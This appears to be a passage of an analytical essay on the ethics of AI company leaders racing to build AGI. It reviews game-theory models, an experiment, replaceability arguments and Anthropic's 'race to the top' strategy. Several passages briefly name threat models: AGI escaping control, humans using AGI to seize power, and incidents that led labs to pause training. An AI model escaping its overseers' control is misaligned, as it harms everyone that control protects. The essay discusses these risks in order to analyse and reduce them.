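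Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a fuller model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across almost all intellectual work. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff. Firms in the worked example face a similar situation at $L = 400$. If both race, each has an expected payoff of −40, which is worse than if neither had started, but a firm that slows alone has an expected payoff of −51.5.

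Private benefits also make the race harder to escape. Suppose a leader would enjoy beating the rival outright as much as another 20 units of profit. The prisoner's dilemma then lasts until $L = 460$ instead of 290, so at $L = 400$ his own ambition turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that people who expect superintelligence to cure ageing have a stronger motive, since building it quickly could decide whether they die or live more or less forever. That wish is understandable, but a leader can't blame his rivals for pressure that comes from his own desires.

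Disagreement about the probabilities can prevent cooperation even between well-meaning people. Suppose an optimist thinks the risk is 5 percent if both firms slow down, 6 percent if one races and 7 percent if both do. Racing is then the better choice for the optimist, whatever the rival does, as long as $L$ is below 3,710. A more cautious rival who accepts the original probabilities, with $L$ at 400, would willingly slow down if the optimist did too, but races because it knows the optimist will. Sincere optimism at one company is therefore enough to start a race, and a cautious leader who has evidence of danger has a strong reason to share it with competitors.

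In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) avoid this difficulty by assuming that both players see the same risks and benefits. Their RAND model has two countries, one of which is certain to develop AGI. The countries race when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of hurrying. When the risks look larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only under some beliefs about the danger.

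### The first model of an AI race

This way of thinking about AI goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

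A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e = 0$, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e = 1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his coauthors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

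$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so } s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

with complete safety whenever $\mu$ is at least $en$. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, which makes the race safer. More teams or more enmity make it more dangerous.

The teams may also know their own capability, or everyone's. If they know everyone's, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. With $\mu = 1$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

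| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and his coauthors. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a rival catching up. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

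The information in this model is about who is ahead, not how dangerous the technology is, so the result counts against boasting about progress but doesn't support keeping safety findings secret. The model also leaves out some things that matter to a moral judgment. A disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's victory at full enmity, and no team can decline to build. Still, enmity depends partly on the leaders. A leader who treats a competitor's success as a calamity raises the risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

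### What makes cooperation likelier

Six years later, three researchers then at OpenAI considered how companies might get out of such a race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count as cooperation any company's keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, even while it competes hard on everything else. A company will cooperate if

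$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Here $p$ is the company's confidence that the other company will cooperate. The payoffs are $a$ for mutual cooperation, $b$ for cooperating alone, $c$ for exploiting a cooperator and $d$ for mutual defection. Each of these five quantities corresponds to a factor that can make cooperation more likely. The last column shows each factor applied separately to the worked example.

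| Factor | Meaning | Effect in the worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | $p$ is high | At $L = 400$, a firm that is more than about 51% confident will slow |
| Shared upside | $a$ is high | If both get 60 for slowing together, slowing with a slow rival pays above 195 instead of 290 |
| Low exposure | $b$ is not too bad | If a firm that slows alone keeps 30, slowing against a racer pays above 290 instead of 630 |
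| Low advantage | $c$ is low | If a lone racer gets only 70, slowing with a slow rival pays above 120 instead of 290 |
| Shared downside | $d$ is low | If the risk when both race is 25%, slowing against a racer pays above 290 instead of 630 |

Leaders can influence most of these. They can publish what they are doing, correct false beliefs about the risks, work with competitors on safety research and accept outside inspection. Laws and liability also change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain from being first to market, don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But distrust can reinforce itself just as trust can, and companies may disagree about what counts as cheating.

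Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they admit that it might not. Companies that enter late can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. If the advantage is small, the gap between 90 and 10 shrinks and much of the pressure to race disappears. A leader who uses the race as a defense should therefore be able to say what his company would lose by finishing second.

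### Whether racing is in the racer's own interest

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to AGI out of self-interest. Their argument does not appeal to morality. It starts with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and revises them twice. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

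| What the country gets if | Usual view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A mutual race has a lower value because AI could cause a catastrophe in several fairly independent ways. AGI might escape control, someone might use obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop AGI from being built. Solving alignment would deal only with the danger of escape. Laws and treaties could reduce the other dangers, but they take time that a race doesn't allow. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if nobody can stop building it.

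They then argue that racing alone is less valuable than usually assumed, because the winner might not get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could prevent a large one by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centres. Very fast progress could produce a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of the AI.

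Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but on their final numbers it never does worse than holding back. Both choices are worth 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. Their argument therefore depends on whether a country can influence its rival's choice. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of holding back when the country races, racing is worth 1.4 on average, and holding back is better only if it raises that chance above about 47 percent.

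They think this influence is substantial. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, and one that holds back can still use cooperation or deterrence. They also argued in 2025 that governments were not yet racing to AGI, citing low state investment and the free movement of researchers. That may have been right about governments, but it would be hard to say the same of the leading companies at the end of 2026.

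The best reply to the argument that racing is a mistake for each firm comes from a model in which firms keep racing at a loss. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Racing therefore isn't necessarily a mistake for any one firm, even if AGI is a bad bet for everyone. This reply is strong when there are many firms and none can influence the others. But in the same model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

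Both sides accept that a leader's restraint can spread and differ mainly about how often it will. A leader who invokes the trap should be able to explain why a commitment from his company wouldn't be credible, or why rivals would ignore it. Dziuda's argument is also only about self-interest. "I would die either way" may explain why a person joined in, but it leaves out the extra risk to everyone else.

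### How people behave in a small race

Whether real people follow these incentives is an empirical question. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of online participants in charge of competing technology companies. In each round, both chose Safe, which moved a company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more at once:

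| Participant's choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 of the 471 recruits made from the second round on.

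Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

The other player's choice did seem to matter. In the main analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were a little over twice as high if the rival had just done so. But the researchers turned to this question only after their predictions had failed, and the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had preregistered. The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is shakier. After a round in which both had played Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to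 switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

The group with the 90 percent maximum is the most interesting for judging leaders. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and calculated that, at this level of risk, the only equilibrium was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players who both did that would never choose Unsafe. Yet people in this group chose it more than half the time, so many of them raced harder than the incentives required. They were members of the public playing for a few pounds. Every pair was in competition, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without a rival. It also left out harm to others, the morally most important feature of the AI race, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

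## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

A leader who expects his rivals to carry on without him may conclude that his own part in the race does no harm. Musk's remark that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" leans on that thought. So does an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, which became public in their later lawsuit. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men were relying on the replaceability argument, which runs as follows:

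1. An AI catastrophe would be terrible.
2. The risk of one would be just as high without my company.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So my company does nothing wrong by building AI.

Hardly any leader disputes that a catastrophe would be terrible. The argument that someone else would build it relies on a factual claim, that the risk would be just as high if they did, and a moral claim, that only a worse outcome can make an act wrong. Both are doubtful. In his email, Altman also assumes that it matters who builds it first, which is a separate defense and needs its own evidence.

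### The weapons scientist and the chemist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that someone else would do the work anyway in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. A hired killer could often say the same, so if the argument excuses the scientist, it may excuse almost everyone. Glover still found it hard to answer, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

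Some people claim only that their part is too small to matter. Glover answers with an example in which a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a plate of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. A week later, the bandits feel guilty about stealing whole lunches, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has hurt nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person has done a fraction of it. An election is different, because a single vote either changes who wins or has no effect on the result. An AI catastrophe also either happens or doesn't, but the risk of one is a matter of degree, so a company that adds a little to the risk can't treat its contribution as zero.

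The scientist's claim is stronger, because he says that his refusal would make no difference. People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this reply fails. The scientist proposes only that people work on weapons when someone equally able would otherwise take the job, and the result would be no worse if everyone followed that rule. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone because the world would be better if all countries disarmed.

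Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, and he can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. (Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and launched xAI a few months later.) Some acts also add to what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. But where the side effects are too weak, Glover accepts the argument and would let the scientist take the job. He adds, not quite seriously, that it may sometimes be better not to say so in print. AI leaders make the argument in interviews, and each time one of them calls the technology inevitable, investors and rivals have a little more reason to think holding back is pointless.

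In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes a chemist called George who has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thinks a utilitarian must say that George should obviously accept. He argues that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. In another case, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, and offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one. Williams writes that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying.

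By the same reasoning, a company that races after a rival has stopped is responsible for its own decision, and the rival hasn't made it race. But a leader who says that competitors leave him no alternative is in the captain's position as well as Jim's. Glover argues against Williams that a person who keeps his hands clean may leave other people worse off. That objection is serious if refusing would make things worse, but if refusing would make things even slightly better, the leader can keep his hands clean and also get a better outcome.

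### How good the replacement would be

William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives the fullest defense of judging a choice only by the difference it makes. A charity worker might save ten lives a week where the next candidate would have saved nine. MacAskill argues that taking the job then saves one life a week. He applies the same subtraction to harm. If an engineer joins a petrochemical company in order to give most of her salary away, and her replacement would have caused at least as much carbon dioxide to enter the air, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people she gives to are better off. MacAskill contrasts this with financial speculation, where a different trader would have hurt different people. His argument applies better to human extinction than to speculation, since the victims would be the same whichever company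 caused it.

But the subtraction also applies to benefits. If rivals would have built equally dangerous AI, they would presumably have built the AI that cures diseases too. A leader who subtracts the harm can't take credit for the cures. He can take credit only for what his replacement wouldn't have done, such as giving away a fortune or paying for safety research that nobody else would fund. MacAskill's example of a good man in a bad industry is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran those factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, whereas a leader in a race tries to outperform his rivals.

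Replacement is also rarely complete. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having sometimes presented the argument too simply, including as a partial defense of potentially harmful jobs. It pointed out that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. An employer may fail to fill the post, and the second-choice candidate is usually less good at it. The replacement also leaves another job, so one person's decision sets off a chain of moves, and its consequences include every step. Todd, one of the organisation's founders, had called this the "Iteration Effect" in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012).

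Suppose again that two companies each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so that closing one cuts the total risk from 19 percent to 10. If the survivor expands, its own chance of causing a catastrophe will rise. The replaceability argument works only if that chance rises all the way to 19 percent. If the survivor only partly replaces the closed company and its chance rises halfway, to 14.5 percent, the closure still lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, which means 360 million fewer expected deaths.

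When an AI company closes, its chips, researchers and money can go to its rivals. Suppose the company had been using a fifth of all the computing power devoted to frontier training. If rivals buy three quarters of its chips and the rest go to other uses, the total falls by 5 percent. The company is easier to replace than the scarcity of excellent researchers suggests, because rivals can hire the ones it lets go. A leader who wanted to shrink the race would do better to keep his staff and chips and turn them to safety work, for as long as he could pay for it.

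Even if another company would build the same systems, doing so would take time. Suppose a company's withdrawal delays the most dangerous systems by six months and leaves the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. Everyone alive then has a 20 percent chance of living six months longer, an average of about five extra weeks per person. That benefit has to be weighed against the harm of cures arriving six months late. The delay might also give researchers time to reduce the risk itself.

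The best answer for the defense is that a company becomes easier to replace as more companies reach the frontier. If several well-funded companies are close together and one withdraws, the field may lose only a few months. This is probably more plausible now than in 2015, when there were far fewer serious competitors. But the leaders helped create this situation. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, Amodei left it to co-found Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each new company gave existing and future founders another rival to cite in their own defense.

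### A small chance of a very large difference

Suppose that a company's withdrawal would almost certainly change nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that the small remaining chance of making a difference matters a great deal. His example is a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases have no effect on any chicken, because a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. But the chance of that is 1 in 25, and the result is an order for 25 more chickens, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. In general, if $n$ people act, one of them triggers a harm of size $B$, and nobody knows which, each act has an expected harm of $B/n$.

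The same reasoning applies to a leader who doubts that his withdrawal would stop the race. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and has a 20 percent chance of happening. If one company withdraws, there is a 1 percent chance that this triggers a wider pause, and the pause would halve the risk to 10 percent. The expected number of deaths avoided is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times (0.20 - 0.10) \times 0.01 = 8{,}000{,}000.$$

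The withdrawal lowers the overall risk only from 20 to 19.9 percent, but that saves about 8 million lives on average. If the chance of triggering a pause were 1 in 10,000, the withdrawal would save 80,000 lives on average, and if the chance were 1 in a million, it would save 800.

The delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die every year from all causes. On the very generous assumption that AI could otherwise save all of them, a 1 percent chance of a one-year pause would mean 600,000 expected deaths. Even then, the pause would have to last more than thirteen years before the expected deaths from delay offset the eight million.

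The 1 percent is a much weaker part of the calculation. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, criticises Kagan's argument with the case of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. On Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should lead on average to about one extra shirt being printed. But a customer who knows these facts also knows that sales will almost certainly not land exactly on the number that triggers a larger print run, so the expected effect of a purchase is close to zero. Kagan accepts that his argument does not apply when a person knows that their act will trigger nothing.

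A leader can claim to be in the same position as the customer. Several rivals have their own money and chips, and the US Treasury secretary has ruled out a pause because of China. If changing their minds would take much more than one company's withdrawal, the chance that withdrawing would trigger a pause may be close to zero.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Richard's customer is one of about 15,000, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and each watches the others closely. The customer also has years of sales figures, but no leading company has ever withdrawn from the race, so nobody has past cases for estimating the effect. A leader who doesn't know the chance should not treat it as zero. If the leader thinks it equally likely to be zero or 1 percent, the right figure to use is the average, half a percent, which still gives four million expected deaths avoided.

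Uncertainty can also support the defense, because withdrawal might hand the lead to a more reckless company. If withdrawing raised the risk by just over a tenth of a percentage point whenever it failed to trigger a pause, the whole gain from withdrawing would disappear. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the calculation can't show that a leader must withdraw. But it does show that "it probably wouldn't change anything" is a very weak reason to continue when the possible harm is this large.

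### Whether only the difference counts

Many people think some acts are wrong even when they change nothing. As 80,000 Hours notes, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is just about to shoot him anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more general account in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). If two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say he made no difference. Parfit argues that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

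Parfit's test implies that both factories on the river acted wrongly, because together they could have saved the fish, though neither could have done so alone. Likewise, if several AI companies would each have caused a catastrophe by racing, none is excused because the others would have caused it anyway. Parfit reaches this result without assigning each party a share of the harm. Kagan illustrates the problem with such shares using five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Dividing the credit gives each person five lives, which would seem to justify the unneeded fifth person in staying to help when he could have gone to save someone else.

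Kagan also doubts that a group's duties can determine what one member should do. "I am not the group, but only a member of the group," he writes. If the other companies are going to race whatever happens, knowing that they should all stop together may not help a leader who has to decide alone. Parfit allowed that someone can belong to a group that does harm and still act rightly. In one of his cases, a man has drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. Another person saves a third party's life in a way that kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. The rescuer is one of the people who together killed him, but did the right thing. A leader can use this defense only if his participation saves people who would otherwise die, not if it merely makes no difference.

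In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that a person who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for it, regardless of how much difference he makes. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of bombers took part, and keeping any one crew at home would not have saved the city, but the crews still destroyed it together. The argument applies well within an AI company, where the chief executive and engineers are deliberately working on one project. None of them can avoid responsibility for it by saying that a colleague would have done the work.

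Kutz's account fits the race between companies less well, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to beat each other. A leader's best defense against Kutz is that rivals don't take part in one another's projects. But a company can contribute to what a rival does without joining it, for example by publishing a method that the rival then uses. Katz, writing about consumers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, doubts that buying a product counts as joining in a group's action, but argues that a purchase can still be a causal contribution to a harm that would have happened anyway. On that view, a leader whose company's research speeds up a competitor may share responsibility for a catastrophe the competitor causes, though presumably less than if his own company had caused it.

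Another objection is that a company that races while others hold back takes advantage of their restraint. Lyons compared voting to pushing a car uphill when six people are enough and eight turn up. Glover replied that someone who stops pushing makes the work harder for the rest, whereas someone who stays home on election day doesn't make voting harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover, answers that not doing one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody else.

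Fairness is a weak objection to a leader in an all-out race, because nobody is making a sacrifice from which he benefits. It becomes a strong objection as soon as a competitor slows down to its own disadvantage and he uses the time to get ahead. He can then no longer say that everyone else would carry on regardless.

### Why a leader is harder to replace than an employee

Williams considered whether George might set a bad precedent by taking the job, and decided that he wouldn't, because George's role was not public enough. Glover similarly argued that most scientists could turn down weapons work without anyone noticing, but that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might matter a great deal. The replaceability argument is therefore much stronger for a junior engineer than for a chief executive.

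A company can fill a chief executive's job quickly. OpenAI's board named an interim chief executive on the day it fired Altman, but it couldn't replace his influence over the staff. Leaders recruit people who might otherwise have worked on something else, and they raise money that might not have gone into AI at all. Their chip orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which eventually makes computing power more plentiful for their rivals too.

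Leaders' decisions can also change what rivals do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had chatbots that it had not released to the general public, and Anthropic had held back an early version of Claude. Both released competing products within months. Someone would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, so OpenAI's decision may have mostly affected the timing, but timing determines how long everyone has to prepare.

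Some evidence suggests that one person's departure does not slow the race. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the race continued. Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience, but public attention alone doesn't make a company slow down. However, neither man could order a training run to stop. A chief executive who stopped one because he thought it too dangerous would be giving up something valuable, which would make his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. His inside knowledge of the risks would also give rivals and governments more reason to take the decision seriously.

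These effects are probably largest for the leading company, because its rivals copy its methods and try to match its pace. A company well behind can more honestly say that its withdrawal would change little.

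## Whether a more careful company may join the race

A leader who says that his company makes no difference can show at most that it does no harm. Several leaders make the stronger claim that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that everyone will be safer if careful people are among those building it. This is a lesser-evil justification, in which the leader admits that he is building something dangerous but argues that staying out would leave the world in more danger.

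Such arguments are sometimes sound. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a coach down a mountain road, nobody can stop the coach from leaving, and a tired man offers to drive instead. The tired man is dangerous too, but the passengers are the same either way, and each of them is safer with him. The objection that they haven't consented to the risk is also much weaker here, since each has good reason to agree. But a founder who starts a new AI company adds a competitor instead of replacing a less careful one, and the less careful company may speed up to stay ahead.

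### Founders who expected to be the careful ones

Altman's 2015 email about getting there before Google was an early version of the argument. When OpenAI launched that December, its founders announced that the world would need a leading institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Musk has often said he helped start OpenAI because he thought Larry Page, then running Google, was careless about the danger. In April 2023, a few months before launching xAI, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would compete with OpenAI and Google by creating a "third option", an AI that sought the truth above all. He thought such an AI would probably spare humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe.

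The same reasoning can support releasing a dangerous product. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, recalls a discussion of the company's draft rules for dangerous models. The top category covered systems that could threaten all of humanity. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might sometimes want to release such a system anyway. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the top two categories unless it could first reduce the risk.

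Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, thinks leaders of AI companies generally excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) says he isn't confident about whether that makes it moral to build the technology. He also asks whether it matters that the builders earn billions of dollars from it. The money gives a leader a strong motive to believe that he is more careful than his competitors, though it doesn't change how dangerous the AI is.

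### How a race to the top is meant to work

Amodei has developed the argument furthest. In his November 2026 essay, he says his "race to the top" is meant to change how other companies behave, and denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. When Anthropic gains a reputation for a responsible practice, good researchers want to work there, and rivals adopt the practice to compete for them. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which helps the public supervise the whole industry.

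Amodei's example comes from recruiting. When candidates accept a job because of some practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though the evidence is his own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may get a false impression of what attracts people.

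The history of safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities, provides better evidence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within nine months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government was also pressing companies for safety policies before its AI summit that November. But CA23 (2026), who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

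Amodei also describes "a real tension" in the race to the top. It works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, replies that the company is running two races at once, pressing its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to reach superintelligence sooner.

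### How much acceleration cancels the benefit

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for the justification to work. Suppose a careful company has a chance $s$ of being the first to build superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe is $r_c$ if it gets there first and $r_o$ if a rival does. Its presence also makes everyone hurry, which adds $a$ to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is then

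$$P = s\,r_c + (1-s)\,r_o + a.$$

Without the company, the risk is simply $r_o$. The company therefore makes the world safer only if

$$a < s\,(r_o - r_c).$$

Say that the careful company has a 25 percent chance of being first, with a 15 percent risk if it is, and that the risk is 30 percent if a rival wins. Ignoring the hurry, the total is $0.25 \times 15 + 0.75 \times 30 = 26.25$ percent. The company has lowered the risk by 3.75 percentage points, or 300 million expected deaths, which would be one of the best things anyone has ever done. If the extra competition raises the risk by more than 3.75 points, the company has made things worse. All of these inputs are invented, and modest changes to them make a large difference:

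| Change to the example | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.75 points |
| The company's chance of being first is 10%, not 25% | 1.5 points |
| The risk is 25%, not 15%, when the company wins | 1.25 points |
| The risk is 20%, not 30%, when a rival wins | 1.25 points |
| After the careful company succeeds, rivals still have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe | 1.6 points |
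| The company's example lowers the risk from 30% to 26% when a rival wins | 6.75 points |

Leaders who talk about winning the race tend to overlook the danger that remains afterwards. If a careful company wins, its competitors will still exist and could cause a catastrophe later. In the example, if the chance that they do is more than about 18 percent, the careful company's win makes the world no safer.

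The last row shows why Amodei puts so much weight on influence. A company that raises its rivals' standards does some good even if it never wins, and it might do nearly as much good from slightly behind. Suppose that by following closely it would have a 10 percent chance of being first and would lower the risk from a rival's victory by three points instead of four. Before counting any acceleration, the benefit of following is 4.2 points, compared with 6.75 for leading. Leading is then better only if the acceleration it causes adds less than 2.55 points more risk than following would.

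Anthropic used to favour following over leading. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team there and resigned in the summer of 2026, describes how this changed. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to want progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Each step may have been reasonable at the time, but the case for leading depends on an estimate of how much it would accelerate the frontier, and nobody has published one.

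### The estimates that flatter the leader

Outsiders can roughly check a company's chance of being first by comparing its models, computing power and revenue with those of its rivals. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as winning the race. Outsiders can also test whether a company's current models behave better than others. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways. That is some evidence of a safety advantage, but the 15 percent in the example concerns systems that nobody has built. Also, in the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused training after serious incidents with their own models.

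Acceleration is harder to estimate. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, cites a report by the independent evaluator METR as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI to build AI has nearly doubled the speed of development. Even if that figure is right, converting it into percentage points of risk takes guesswork. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race because it advances the frontier itself, Chinese companies train their models on its models' outputs, and OpenAI and Google feel more pressure to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

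A leader's estimate of how dangerous it would be for a rival to win is the one most open to wishful thinking. He can't test a competitor's private intentions, and thinking worse of them makes his own company look better. Zarkesh believes this gives Anthropic an institutional incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI. Employees have a personal incentive too, because "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh did not fully notice this bias until after leaving.

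One former employee's account can't establish how a whole company thinks, and someone who has just quit has a reason to defend that decision. But the letter is not hostile. Zarkesh believes Amodei cares immensely about the world and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. The incentive Zarkesh describes would also affect any other leader who uses the argument, including Altman when he considered Google and Musk when he considered both.

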